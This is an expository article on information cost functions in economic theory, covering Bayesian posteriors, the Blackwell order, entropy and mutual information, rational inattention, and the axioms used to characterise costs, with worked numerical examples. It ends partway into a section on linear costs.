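# Information costs defined on posterior beliefs: axioms, prior invariance and the place of mutual information

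## Experiments, posterior beliefs and the two ways to write a cost

In economics and decision theory, an information cost function assigns a number to the money, time, effort or attention that a person or firm gives up to learn something before making a choice. Such functions are central to rational inattention, a theory that the economist Christopher Sims introduced in papers of 1998 and 2003. In this theory, people could learn almost anything relevant to their decision, but they weigh learning against its cost and choose to stay partly ignorant.

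The behaviour a model predicts depends heavily on the cost function the modeller chooses. According to *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (Csaba, 2021), if people update their beliefs correctly and nothing restricts their preferences, the assumed shape of the cost fully determines the patterns in their behaviour. Modellers can seldom observe the cost, so economists have looked for axioms, which are general statements about how a cost of information ought to behave, and have worked out which functions satisfy them. One such axiom requires that a more informative source never cost less. Different lists of axioms lead to different functions. Some single out mutual information, a quantity from communication theory that Sims used, and others exclude it. Part of the disagreement is about what a cost is a function of.

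### States, signals and beliefs

The models start from a finite list of states of the world, exactly one of which is true. The decision maker does not know which, and has a prior, which is a probability for each state before any learning. In *Experimental Cost of Information*, Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini (2021) give the example of a buyer who faces a long contract full of clauses and add-ons. The buyer does not know the contract's total cost, and each possible total is a state.

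An experiment is a rule that gives, for each state, a probability distribution over signals. For the buyer, reading the contract closely and hiring a consultant to read it are both experiments. Liang (2022), in the graduate lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, uses "signal" for the whole rule, whereas in older statistical usage the rule is the experiment and a signal is one of its possible results.

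The running example has two states, 1 and 2, and two signals, s and t. In state 1 the experiment produces s with probability 0.9 and t with probability 0.1. In state 2 it produces each with probability 0.5. So s is mild evidence for state 1, and t is stronger evidence for state 2.

Bayes' rule turns a signal into a new belief, the posterior. Suppose the prior on state 1 is 1/2. Signal s appears with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. State 1 contributes 0.45 of this, so after s the decision maker assigns state 1 probability 0.45/0.7, or 0.643. Signal t appears with probability 0.3, of which state 1 contributes 0.05, so the posterior after t is 0.05/0.3, or 0.167.

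The same rule is easier to apply in odds form. The posterior odds of state 1 against state 2 are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the signal in state 1 divided by its probability in state 2. The ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for s and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for t. Both ratios depend only on the experiment. If the prior on state 1 is 0.9, the prior odds are 9 to 1. After s the odds become 16.2 to 1, a posterior of 0.942. After t they become 1.8 to 1, a posterior of 0.643.

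| Prior on state 1 | Signal | Probability of the signal | Posterior on state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | s | 0.70 | 0.643 |
| 0.5 | t | 0.30 | 0.167 |
| 0.9 | s | 0.86 | 0.942 |
| 0.9 | t | 0.14 | 0.643 |

The belief 0.643 appears twice, once after encouraging news and once after discouraging news. This coincidence illustrates that we cannot infer from a posterior alone which signal produced it or what the decision maker's prior was.

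Each half of the table describes a posterior distribution, the distribution of updated beliefs that an experiment induces from a given prior. (In statistics the phrase usually means a single updated belief.) The mean of this distribution is always the prior. At prior 1/2 it is 0.7 × 0.643 + 0.3 × 0.167 = 0.5, and at prior 0.9 it is 0.86 × 0.942 + 0.14 × 0.643 = 0.9. Multiplying each posterior by the probability of its signal gives the probability that state 1 holds and that signal appears. At prior 1/2 these products are 0.45 and 0.05, and they add up to the prior probability of state 1 because some signal must appear. Liang's more intuitive reason is that a person who expected new information to change their mind in a particular direction should have changed it already.

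The converse also holds. If the prior gives every state positive probability, then every distribution over beliefs whose mean is the prior comes from some experiment. In one such experiment, the probability of a signal in a given state is the posterior on that state times the overall probability of reaching that posterior, divided by the prior on the state. For the posterior 0.643 at prior 1/2, this gives 0.643 × 0.7/0.5 = 0.9 in state 1 and 0.357 × 0.7/0.5 = 0.5 in state 2, which are the probabilities of s in the original example. At a fixed prior, choosing an experiment is therefore the same as choosing a posterior distribution whose mean is the prior.

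### Comparing experiments

Some experiments are plainly better than others. Suppose an assistant runs the experiment and always reports s correctly, but on seeing t tosses a fair coin to decide whether to report s or t. The decision maker now hears s with probability 0.95 in state 1 and 0.75 in state 2. This garbled version can hardly be worth more than the original. The Blackwell order, named after the statistician David Blackwell, ranks one experiment above another if adding noise of this kind to the first can produce the second.

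Blackwell's theorem of 1951, which Liang proves in full for finite sets, links this definition to two others. One experiment is above another in the order exactly when it is at least as useful in every decision problem and at every prior. This is also equivalent to its posterior distribution being more spread out around the same mean, in the sense that every convex function of the posterior has at least as high an average. In the garbled experiment, for example, the posteriors on state 1 at prior 1/2 are 0.559 (with probability 0.85) and 0.167 (with probability 0.15), so garbling has moved the upper belief towards the prior. The version with convex functions explains why such functions appear throughout the theory of information costs. The ranking does not depend on the prior either, since Denti and colleagues' results imply that if one experiment spreads beliefs more than another at a single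 prior that gives every state positive probability, it does so at every such prior.

Many pairs of experiments have no ranking. If the two states in the running example switch roles, so that s has probability 0.5 in state 1 and 0.9 in state 2, the posteriors on state 1 at prior 1/2 become 0.357 and 0.833, instead of 0.167 and 0.643. Neither pair encloses the other, so neither distribution is a spread of the other. The new experiment can make a person more confident of state 1 and the original can make them more confident of state 2, so which is preferable depends on the decision. A cost that never falls when the experiment becomes more informative in this order is Blackwell monotone. Nearly everyone accepts this requirement, but it does not determine the relative cost of unranked experiments. Two quantities from information theory are often used to do so.

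The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence compares two probability distributions. It is the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them, taken under the first. Write P₁ and P₂ for the distributions over signals in states 1 and 2. With natural logarithms, for which the unit is the nat, the example gives

D(P₁‖P₂) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.368

D(P₂‖P₁) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.511

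Since Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, it adds the log-likelihood ratio to the log odds. The two divergences, which are calculated without a prior, thus measure how far the experiment moves the log odds towards the truth on average, by 0.368 when the true state is 1 and by 0.511 when it is 2. The second is larger because t is the strongest evidence available and is common only in state 2. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions coincide, and it is infinite when a signal that can occur under the first distribution is impossible under the second. It adds up over independent repetitions, so two independent runs of the experiment have divergences of about 0.736 and 1.022.

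Shannon entropy, by contrast, is a property of a single belief. For a belief p it is H(p) = −Σ p(θ) ln p(θ), summing over the states θ. It measures uncertainty, and is zero when the decision maker is sure of the state and greatest when all states are equally likely. With two states, a belief that gives each state probability 1/2 has an entropy of 0.693 nats, and one that gives probability 0.9 to one of them has 0.325. Mutual information, the cost that Sims's followers use most, is the expected reduction in entropy from prior to posterior.

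### A cost on the experiment or a cost on the beliefs

A modeller can attach the cost of learning to the experiment or to the beliefs that result from it. Denti and colleagues trace the first practice to Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory of 1950 and the second to Sims's 2003 paper. In the statistical tradition, a function h assigns a cost h(P) to each experiment P, while in rational inattention a function c assigns a cost c(μ) to each posterior distribution μ.

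Liang connects costs that ignore the prior with a physical cost of producing information or a market price. For example, a survey of a thousand households costs the same whoever commissions it. Costs that vary with the prior better fit the effort of processing information. An article about a proposed tax change takes less effort to read for someone who already understands the change.

Working with beliefs simplifies rational inattention problems. A decision maker picks the best action for the posterior they hold, so the benefit of an experiment depends only on the distribution of posteriors it induces. If the cost also depends only on this distribution, the problem reduces to choosing a distribution μ, with its mean fixed at the prior, to maximise expected payoff minus c(μ).

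When the prior is fixed, each representation can be converted into the other. A cost c on posterior distributions gives each experiment P the cost of the posterior distribution it induces. A cost h on experiments gives each posterior distribution μ the lowest h(P) among the experiments that induce μ. The minimum is needed because several experiments can induce the same μ. For example, an experiment that prints its signal s in red or blue according to a coin toss is no more informative than one that prints s in a single colour, but h could assign it a higher cost. If h assigns equivalent experiments the same cost, converting in either direction and back returns the original function. Denti and colleagues therefore regard the difference between the two approaches as negligible for a single decision maker with one fixed prior.

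The function h assigns one number to the experiment in the running example, and that number applies to both halves of the table. The same experiment generates a posterior distribution with mean 0.5 under one prior and mean 0.9 under the other, and nothing in the definition of c requires it to assign the two distributions the same number. Every cost on experiments generates a cost on posterior distributions, but not every cost on posterior distributions comes from a cost on experiments, because the mean of a posterior distribution is its prior and an experiment has no prior in it. In their 2021 working paper, Denti and colleagues show that, for a decision maker who runs a single experiment, a cost on posterior distributions comes from a cost on experiments exactly when it assigns the same number to any two posterior distributions that the same experiments generate, whatever their means.

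In the extreme case, someone is already certain of state 1. No signal changes their beliefs, so every experiment induces the same posterior distribution, with all its weight on the prior. A cost on beliefs that is zero when beliefs do not change is then zero for every experiment, while a cost on experiments is unchanged. This matters most in games, where a player's prior is often a belief about what an opponent has done, so the model has to explain the prior too.

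Dependence on the prior is not in itself a mistake. The benefit of information depends on the prior. Suppose the decision maker earns 1 for guessing the state correctly and 0 otherwise. At prior 1/2 the experiment raises the chance of a correct guess from 0.5 to 0.7. At prior 0.9 it doesn't raise the chance at all, because state 1 remains the better guess even after signal t. The dispute is only about the cost, which can also depend on the prior for legitimate reasons. If a person can run several experiments in sequence and decide after each whether to continue, the expected total cost depends on how likely the signals are, and therefore on the prior, even when each experiment has a fixed cost. Denti and colleagues ask that the dependence have a source like this, so that the modeller cannot choose it freely.

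### Three properties that share the name of invariance

Authors in this field call several different properties "invariance", and mixing them up can make compatible theorems look contradictory.

A cost is prior-invariant if a given experiment costs the same whatever the prior, so in the running example the cost is the same at priors 0.5 and 0.9. Bloedel and Zhong (2020), in *The Cost of Optimally Acquired Information*, use "Prior-Invariance" in this sense and contrast it with costs that must depend on the decision maker's beliefs. Liang calls such invariant costs "prior-independent".

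A cost is uniformly posterior-separable if one convex function φ, the potential, serves for every prior. The cost is then the average of φ over the posteriors, minus φ at the prior. What stays constant here is the function, and the cost of an experiment may still vary. With φ written as a function of the belief in state 1, the experiment costs

0.7 φ(0.643) + 0.3 φ(0.167) − φ(0.5) at prior 0.5, and

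0.86 φ(0.942) + 0.14 φ(0.643) − φ(0.9) at prior 0.9.

The same φ stands in both lines, but at different points, and the two results will in general be different numbers.

Some papers also call this second property prior invariance. De Oliveira and Mensch (2025), in *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences*, allow a cost to draw on a set of convex functions and call it "prior invariant" when the same set applies at every prior. If the set has a single member, the cost is uniformly posterior-separable. Mutual information is their leading example, but it is not prior-invariant under Bloedel and Zhong's definition, since its value for a fixed experiment changes with the prior. Readers need to check which definition each paper uses before comparing the theorems.

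A compression-invariant cost does not change when the modeller splits or merges states that the experiment does not distinguish. In the example, the modeller could split state 2 into 2a and 2b, according to whether it is raining in a distant town, and give each a prior probability of 1/4. The experiment still produces s with probability 0.9 in state 1 and 0.5 in both 2a and 2b. After s the posteriors on the three states are 0.643, 0.179 and 0.179; after t they are 0.167, 0.417 and 0.417. The decision maker learns as much as before about state 1 and nothing about the rain, so a compression-invariant cost stays the same. It may still change when the prior on state 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so it need not be prior-invariant.

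Csaba uses "invariance" for a broader requirement that implies this one, and points out that it treats all states symmetrically, which is restrictive when some states are harder to tell apart than others. A thermometer must be more precise to separate 20 degrees from 21 than to separate 20 from 40, but a cost that depends only on probabilities cannot reflect the difference.

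## Mutual information as the cost of attention, 1948 to 2015

Mutual information came to economics from communications engineering. Claude Shannon published the underlying theory in 1948 to describe how much information a telegraph wire or radio link can carry. One of its main results relates the entropy of a belief to the number of yes/no questions needed to remove the uncertainty. Sims later used the theory to put a limit on attention.

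### Entropy as a count of questions

Suppose a source sends one of four letters. A has probability 1/2, B has 1/4, and C and D have 1/8 each. Someone who wants to know the letter can ask "Is it A?", then if necessary "Is it B?", then "Is it C?". This takes one question half the time, two a quarter of the time and three otherwise, so the average is 1.75. The entropy of this distribution, using base-2 logarithms, is also 1.75 bits, and no other sequence of yes-or-no questions has a lower average.

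The match is exact because every probability is a power of one half. With three equally likely letters, the entropy is 1.585 bits, but the best method ("Is it A?", then "Is it B?") takes 1.667 questions on average. For any single problem, the best average lies between the entropy and the entropy plus one. The gap narrows if the questioner asks about several independent letters jointly. Two letters make nine equally likely pairs, which take 3.222 questions on average, or 1.611 per letter. Blocks of five letters take 1.589 per letter. With blocks of N letters, the excess over the entropy is less than 1/N per letter and reaches zero only in the limit.

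Most learning leaves some uncertainty, so the relevant quantity is the reduction in entropy. In the running example at prior 1/2, the experiment lowers entropy by 0.102 nats on average, which is 0.147 bits. The decision maker cannot ask a fraction of a question, but can reproduce the experiment by randomizing. With probability 0.4 they ask "Is it state 1?" and record s for yes and t for no. With probability 0.5 they record s without asking, and with probability 0.1 they record t without asking. This yields s with probability 0.9 in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2, as required, and uses 0.4 questions on average. No scheme for a single problem uses fewer on average, because the probability of s has to differ by 0.4 between the states and only asking a question can create a difference.

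So the count is nearly three times the mutual information. The average falls towards 0.147 only if the decision maker handles many independent copies of the problem as one block. Bloedel and Zhong note in a footnote that, because bits are indivisible, mutual information only approximates the expected number of questions in any individual problem. Many economists omit this qualification when they justify the cost.

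Shannon also derived entropy from axioms. He required a measure of uncertainty to be continuous in the probabilities and to grow with the number of equally likely possibilities. He also required that splitting a choice into two successive choices leave total uncertainty unchanged when the later choice is weighted by the probability of reaching it. Only entropy, up to a choice of unit, meets all three requirements. Shannon considered the coding results more important than this theorem. Economists later found a different axiom, about merging states, that singles out mutual information among costs of learning.

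### Two formulas for one quantity

Write π for the prior, P(s|θ) for the probability of signal s in state θ, and p(θ|s) for the posterior. Let Q(s) be the unconditional probability of the signal, which is the average of P(s|θ) over states with the prior as weights. In this notation mutual information, the expected fall in entropy, is

I = H(π) − Σ Q(s) H(p(·|s)),

with the sum over signals. It is also the expected KL divergence of the signal distribution in the true state from the unconditional one,

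I = Σ π(θ) P(s|θ) ln[P(s|θ)/Q(s)],

with the sum over states and signals.

The two are equal because the probability that θ holds and s appears has two factorisations, π(θ)P(s|θ) and Q(s)p(θ|s). It follows that P(s|θ)/Q(s) = p(θ|s)/π(θ). Substituting both facts into the second formula gives

I = Σ Q(s) p(θ|s) ln[p(θ|s)/π(θ)],

which is the expected KL divergence of the posterior from the prior, the form that Lipnowski and Ravid (2023), in *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*, use as their definition. Now split the logarithm. The terms in ln p(θ|s) add up to minus the expected posterior entropy. In the terms in −ln π(θ), the posteriors average back to the prior, so those terms add up to H(π).

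In the running example at prior 1/2, the prior entropy is 0.693 and the average posterior entropy is 0.7 × 0.652 + 0.3 × 0.451 = 0.591, so mutual information is 0.693 − 0.591 = 0.102. The other method starts from Q, which gives s probability 0.7 and t probability 0.3. The table uses this method for three priors, with values in nats.

| Prior on state 1 | Q(s) | D(P₁‖Q) | D(P₂‖Q) | Mutual information |
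|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.116 | 0.087 | 0.102 |
| 0.9 | 0.860 | 0.007 | 0.365 | 0.043 |
| 0.99 | 0.896 | 0.0001 | 0.493 | 0.005 |

As the prior on state 1 rises towards 1, Q moves towards P₁ and the divergence in state 1 falls towards zero. The divergence in state 2 grows towards D(P₂‖P₁) = 0.511, but it is weighted by the probability of state 2, which shrinks. When state 1 is nearly certain, mutual information is therefore roughly 0.511 times the probability of state 2.

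Replacing the unconditional distribution Q in the second formula with any other distribution over signals raises the result by the divergence of Q from the replacement. Q is therefore the distribution closest, on average, to the signal distributions that the experiment produces in each state. An experiment has a higher cost when these distributions are further from Q on average. *Modeling information acquisition* (Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto, 2026) takes this minimisation of average divergence as the starting point for a wider family of costs.

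### Sims and limited capacity

Sims was trying to explain why, in macroeconomic data, prices and spending respond to events slowly and smoothly, while individual behaviour also has a lot of erratic noise. Economists had explained the slowness with menu costs (the costs of changing a price) or delays in the arrival of news, among other devices. In *Rational Inattention*, Sims (2006) argued that these devices fit the pattern only with elaborate assumptions that are hard to connect to observation. Limited attention might produce both the slowness and the noise with fewer free parameters.

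Sims modelled the person as a communication channel, which has a set of inputs, a set of outputs and a probability distribution of outputs for each input. Mathematically, a channel is an experiment whose states are the inputs. Its capacity is the largest mutual information it can achieve between input and output. In *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003), actions can depend on observations only through a channel of finite capacity. This constraint has effects much like those of an adjustment cost or noisy data, in that people respond slowly even when nothing prevents them from acting at once.

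Shannon's theory offered a reason to choose mutual information over other measures. He had proved that one can send any kind of message through any physical medium at a rate as close to capacity as desired. Sims used this generality to justify treating a person's limits in the same way, without a theory of the brain. However, as with the count of questions, getting close to capacity generally requires coding long stretches of material together, which causes delay. It is not obvious that a shopper making one decision can do this.

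In his 2006 paper, Sims intended the measure for information that is already freely available but that a person lacks the capacity to use, such as the prices and company news in a daily paper. He separated this from "wiring", the cost of subscriptions, telephone lines and internet connections. Bits measure wiring well, but its price per bit has little to do with the cost of thinking. He also set apart costly investigation. The head of a drug company might approve a clinical trial, commission a focus group to compare two packages, or step outside to see whether it is raining. If the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand, each of these actions yields exactly one bit, but we would not expect them to cost the same. Sims concluded that bits are probably the wrong measure for investigation.

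He applied this point to work in finance in which investors face a cost for each bit by which they reduce their uncertainty about an asset's return. He argued that professional traders are mostly uncertain about things nobody has made public, and that amateurs cannot reduce their uncertainty as far as they like at a constant cost per bit. According to Bloedel and Zhong, he repeated in 2010 that the cost of producing new information need not be related to the cost of processing existing information. They add that economists have nevertheless used mutual information widely, including in settings where the coding argument has no clear relevance.

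### From capacity to the logit rule

The early models were hard to solve. With a quadratic payoff and normally distributed uncertainty, the optimal signal is also normal, but most other cases had to be solved numerically. In a 2006 paper, Sims studied a person who chooses how much to consume without knowing their wealth exactly. He found that the density of wealth given consumption is an exponential function of utility, multiplied by a term that depends only on wealth. He could not find a matching formula for consumption given wealth.

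Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, obtained such a formula by limiting the decision maker to a finite list of actions. Action a gives a payoff of u(a,θ) in state θ. The decision maker can choose any experiment, at a cost of λ per nat of mutual information, and then picks the action with the highest expected payoff.

They first showed that the problem can be stated without signals. Suppose two signals with different posteriors lead to the same action. The decision maker could merge them and take the same action, with the same expected payoff. Because entropy is strictly concave, the merged experiment reduces entropy by less and so costs less. An optimal experiment therefore has at most one posterior for each action, and each signal amounts to a recommended action.

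What remains is to choose P(a|θ), the probability of each action in each state. With Q(a) now standing for the unconditional probability of action a, the decision maker maximises

Σ π(θ) P(a|θ) u(a,θ) − λ Σ π(θ) P(a|θ) ln[P(a|θ)/Q(a)],

where both sums run over states and actions, and the probabilities in each state must add up to 1.

Consider a small increase in P(a|θ). The payoff rises at the rate π(θ)u(a,θ). The cost changes through P(a|θ) itself and also through Q(a), which contains it. The derivatives are λπ(θ)[ln P(a|θ) + 1] and −λπ(θ)[ln Q(a) + 1], so the ones cancel. Let π(θ)m(θ) be the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint for state θ, and divide everything by π(θ). At the optimum, every action in use satisfies

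u(a,θ) − λ ln[P(a|θ)/Q(a)] = m(θ).

The right-hand side is the same for all actions in a given state. Solving for the probability gives P(a|θ) = Q(a) exp[(u(a,θ) − m(θ))/λ]. Since these probabilities add up to 1, exp[m(θ)/λ] must equal the sum of Q(b) exp[u(b,θ)/λ] over all actions b. Substituting this produces the modified logit rule:

P(a|θ) = Q(a) exp[u(a,θ)/λ] / Σ Q(b) exp[u(b,θ)/λ].

The non-negativity constraint on P(a|θ) never binds for an action in use, because the marginal cost of lowering P(a|θ) grows without limit as it approaches zero.

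The weights Q(a) are still part of the decision maker's strategy. Multiplying the optimality condition by π(θ)P(a|θ) and summing over actions and states shows that the objective equals the prior average of m(θ), which is λ times the prior average of ln Σ Q(b) exp[u(b,θ)/λ]. The decision maker chooses the weights to maximise this expression. At the optimum, the ratio of exp[u(a,θ)/λ] to the denominator of the logit rule has a prior average of 1 for every action in use and at most 1 for every unused action. Caplin, Dean and Leahy set out the conditions for unused actions in 2019, and Engh (2026) has since derived both sets of results from optimal transport theory, for arbitrary sets of actions.

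With two equally likely states, a reward of 1 for naming the true one and 0 otherwise, and λ = 0.5, each guess has weight 1/2 by symmetry. The weights cancel, so the probability of a correct guess is e²/(e² + 1) = 0.881. This requires 0.328 nats of information at a cost of 0.164, leaving a net payoff of 0.717. Guessing without learning yields 0.5. Learning the state for certain would cost 0.347 and leave 0.653. The experiment from the running example gives an accuracy of 0.7 at a cost of 0.051, leaving 0.649.

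The weights matter when the prior is unequal. At a prior of 0.7 on state 1, the optimal weights are 0.763 on guessing state 1 and 0.237 on guessing state 2. The person is right 96 per cent of the time in state 1 and 70 per cent of the time in state 2, and their confidence after either guess is again 0.881. At a prior of 0.9, their confidence in state 1 is already above 0.881. The average ratio for guessing state 2 is 0.861, below 1, so they learn nothing and always guess state 1.

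### What the rule added to logit

If the prior treats all actions alike, every Q(a) is the same and the formula becomes the multinomial logit, probably the most common model of discrete choice in applied economics. Economists usually justified logit either by adding a random error to each option's value, drawn from an extreme-value distribution with no clear psychological basis, or by appealing to an axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce. The axiom requires the ratio of two options' probabilities to stay the same whatever other options are available. Matějka and McKay instead derived logit behaviour from costly learning, and their version avoids a well-known defect.

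The economist Gérard Debreu had pointed out the defect in 1960. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to take a bus or a train. If the company adds a second bus that differs only in colour, which doesn't matter to the traveller, ordinary logit gives each of the three options a probability of 1/3. In the rational inattention model, a traveller who knows in advance that the two buses are equivalent treats them as one option, and the train keeps its probability of 1/2.

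In the model, adding an option can also make an existing one more likely to be chosen. Let λ = 0.5 and let state 1 have probability 0.75. Action 1 pays 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, and action 2 pays 1/2 in both. With only these two actions, learning isn't worth its cost and the person always takes action 2. Now add action 3, which pays 2 in state 1 and −2 in state 2. The person now finds it worthwhile to learn a good deal about the state before deciding. When the evidence points to state 2 they take action 1, so its overall probability rises from zero to about 0.25. No model in which people maximise a randomly varying utility can produce this increase.

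The formula is the same whether the person faces a cost per nat or has a fixed capacity, as in Sims's 2003 model. With a fixed capacity, λ becomes the shadow price, the value of a little more capacity. The two versions respond differently to a change in stakes. In the matching problem with a cost per nat, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving λ and raises accuracy from 0.881 to 0.982, but with a fixed capacity of 0.328 nats, accuracy stays at 0.881 whatever the reward.

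The rule is simple enough for economists to estimate from ordinary choice data. Wang (2026), in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, applies it to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for short tasks, who don't know in advance how hard a task will be for them. The estimated cost of information is lowest, and close to zero, when the posting describes both what the worker must do and how much of it there is. Halving the cost would raise the average probability of taking a task from 2.6 to 8.9 per cent. Because Wang assumes a mutual information cost, the study estimates the size of that cost but does not test whether mutual information is the right measure.

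Matějka and McKay motivate the cost as a price per yes/no question, which suits a worker reading a job posting. Some of their other examples, such as a firm deciding how long to interview job candidates and a traveller asking other people about a bus route, fit Sims's distinction less well. Sims had listed interviews with experts as costly investigation, the kind of information that he thought bits measure badly.

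### Near-certain priors and similar states

Two properties of mutual information, both visible in the formulas above, later drew most of the criticism. The first is that the cost falls to zero as the prior approaches certainty. The running experiment costs 0.102 at a prior of 1/2 but only 0.005 at a prior of 0.99. This fits the effort of reading better than the price of a survey or a clinical trial. A long dispute followed over whether a cost should depend on the prior at all.

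The other property, the symmetry that Csaba points out, is that all states are equally hard to tell apart, so they affect behaviour only through the prior and the payoffs. Suppose a person earns 1 for saying correctly whether the temperature is above or below 20 degrees, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and λ is 0.5. The logit rule gives an accuracy of 0.881 at both 19.9 and 5 degrees. The probability of answering "above" is 0.119 at every temperature below the threshold and jumps to 0.881 above it. Bloedel and colleagues count such jumps among the model's unrealistic predictions, because the corresponding curve in laboratory experiments is S-shaped.

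## From entropy to general axioms: monotonicity and posterior separability, 2013 to 2025

Both complaints concern the formula that Sims took from Shannon, and the theory does not depend on that formula, since a person can weigh learning against its cost whatever form the cost takes. In a 2013 working paper, the economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean generalised the entropy formula to a wider family of costs. Others then tried to find out which assumptions lead to that family, starting from ones that almost nobody disputes.

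### Axioms that choices cannot refute

Three axioms are weaker than all the rest. Learning nothing costs nothing. A more informative experiment never costs less, which is Blackwell monotonicity. And randomising between two experiments costs no more than the average of their costs. If μ and ν are posterior distributions with the same prior, the third axiom, convexity, is

c(αμ + (1 − α)ν) ≤ αc(μ) + (1 − α)c(ν),

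where α is the chance of running the first experiment.

Cheng and Kim (2024), in *Blackwell-Monotone Information Costs*, explain the second axiom with two medical tests. Test A costs $10 and is right 80 per cent of the time, for infected and healthy people alike. Test B costs $12 and is right for 85 per cent of infected people but only 60 per cent of healthy ones. A seller with only test A can produce B's results, so nobody needs to pay $12 for B. The seller reports a positive whenever A is positive, and when A is negative, tosses a coin twice and reports a positive only if both tosses land heads. Infected people then get a positive with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85, and healthy people get a negative with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

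Convexity has the same kind of defence. Suppose it costs 1 to learn the state for certain, and a service that reveals the state half the time and otherwise reports nothing costs 0.8. A person can get the same information at an expected cost of 0.5 by tossing a coin and learning the state only on heads.

In both cases the price list breaks the axiom, but the person's behaviour doesn't, because nobody buys the overpriced item. A formula that Henrique de Oliveira, Tommaso Denti, Maximilian Mihm and Kemal Ozbek proved in 2017, and that de Oliveira and Mensch restate, makes the point general. Call a finite set of available actions a menu. Let B(F, μ) be the expected payoff from menu F for someone who learns μ and then acts, and let V(F) be the value of facing F after subtracting the cost of the best learning. Since the person could always have chosen μ, V(F) is at least B(F, μ) − c(μ). So c(μ)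 is at least B(F, μ) − V(F) for every menu, and the cost that behaviour reveals is the largest of these lower bounds:

c(μ) = sup over F of [B(F, μ) − V(F)].

For any one menu, B(F, μ) is linear in μ and never falls as μ becomes more informative. The pointwise maximum of many such functions is convex and Blackwell monotone. An observer who infers the cost function from choices will therefore always recover one with both properties, whatever the true cost function was.

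### What choices can refute

Caplin and Dean showed in 2015 which data no cost function can explain. The data record how often a person takes each action in each state, because the overall frequency of each action doesn't show how much the person knows. *Rationally Inattentive Behavior* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2019) points out that in the matching problem with two equally likely states, someone who gives each answer half the time could be fully informed, partly informed or tossing a coin.

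Bayes' rule turns these data into beliefs. Suppose the states are equally likely and a person names state 1 exactly as often as the running example produces signal s. Their average belief in state 1 is then 0.643 when they name state 1 and 0.167 when they name state 2. Economists call these average beliefs revealed posteriors.

The first condition, no improving action switches, requires each action to be the best one available at its revealed posterior. The person above meets this condition if a correct answer pays 1 in both states. If correctly naming state 2 pays 2 instead, the person fails, because when the probability of state 1 is 0.643, naming state 1 is worth 0.643 and naming state 2 is worth 2 × 0.357 = 0.714.

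The second condition, no improving attention cycles, applies to several menus at the same prior. Suppose a person is right 80 per cent of the time when the reward is 1, and 70 per cent of the time when it is 2. The expected payoffs add up to 0.8 + 1.4 = 2.2. If the person had swapped the two ways of learning between the problems, the total would have been 0.7 + 1.6 = 2.3. The swap would have left the total cost of learning unchanged, so no cost function can explain why the person didn't make it. The condition rules out every such gain, including those from longer chains of swaps.

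Dean and Neligh (2017), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, report that the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for some cost function to explain the data. In their experiment with varying rewards, 81 per cent of subjects showed no significant violation of either. Because the cost may change with the prior in any way, the conditions do not restrict how a person's behaviour at one prior relates to their behaviour at another.

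With enough data, an observer can confirm that a cost exists and also recover it. In the symmetric matching problem, an extra unit of accuracy is worth the reward r, so its marginal cost at the optimum is also r. Let r(a) be the reward at which the person chooses accuracy a. The cost of reaching accuracy q is the integral of r(a) from 0.5, the accuracy of a guess, to q. For a person who follows the logit rule with λ = 0.5, r(a) is 0.5 ln[a/(1 − a)]. The integral up to 0.881 is 0.164, which matches the cost given by the mutual information formula.

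Caplin and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which they recover the cost by integrating payoffs along a path from the prior to the posteriors. Besides the two conditions above, the result needs an axiom they call Completeness, which requires nearly every possible set of posteriors to occur in some decision problem, though some beliefs that rule out a state may be missing. The cost they recover is still very general, because the amount that one posterior contributes can depend on which other posteriors might have occurred instead.

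### Checking a formula for monotonicity

A modeller who defines a cost directly on experiments still has to make sure that it is monotone, since otherwise some experiments, like test A, will cost less than experiments that are less informative. This is simple with two signals, s and t. An experiment can be written as a list x of the probabilities of signal s in each state, so that the running example is (0.9, 0.5). Cheng and Kim show that the experiments less informative than x are exactly those of the form ax + b(1 − x), where a is the probability of reporting s after s, and b is the probability of reporting s after t.

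There are thus two basic ways to degrade an experiment. One occasionally replaces s by t, which moves x in the direction −x. The other occasionally replaces t by s, which moves x in the direction 1 − x. All other ways combine these two. If a cost C is differentiable and unaffected by relabelling the signals, it is Blackwell monotone exactly when it does not rise in either direction, at any x:

x·∇C(x) ≥ 0 ≥ (1 − x)·∇C(x),

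where ∇C is the list of partial derivatives.

A modeller might assume that an experiment costs more the further its signal probabilities are from ½, and write C = (x₁ − ½)² + (x₂ − ½)². At (0.9, 0.5) the partial derivatives are 0.8 and 0, and the right-hand term is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. This is positive, so the formula fails. It assigns a cost of only 0.16 to the original experiment but 0.265 to the garbled one, (0.95, 0.75), from the assistant who sometimes misreports t. The formula (x₁ − x₂)² passes, with values of 0.32 and −0.32 at the same point.

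For more than two signals, the corresponding test still works if a mixture of two experiments never costs more than the more costly of the two. Cheng and Kim also settle the case in which the cost is a sum over signals, Σ g(v), where v lists the probabilities of one signal in each state. Such a cost is monotone exactly when g is sublinear, which means that g(kv) = kg(v) for any positive k and that g(v + w) ≤ g(v) + g(w). The first condition applies when a coin toss decides whether a signal is printed in red or blue. This splits v into two halves, and the cost should not change. The second applies when two signals are merged. This adds their lists together and loses information, so the cost should not rise.

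### One price for each belief

Convexity allows a random mixture of information structures to cost less than the average of their costs. Linearity, a stronger axiom, requires the mixture's cost to equal that average, which is enough to assign each posterior its own cost.

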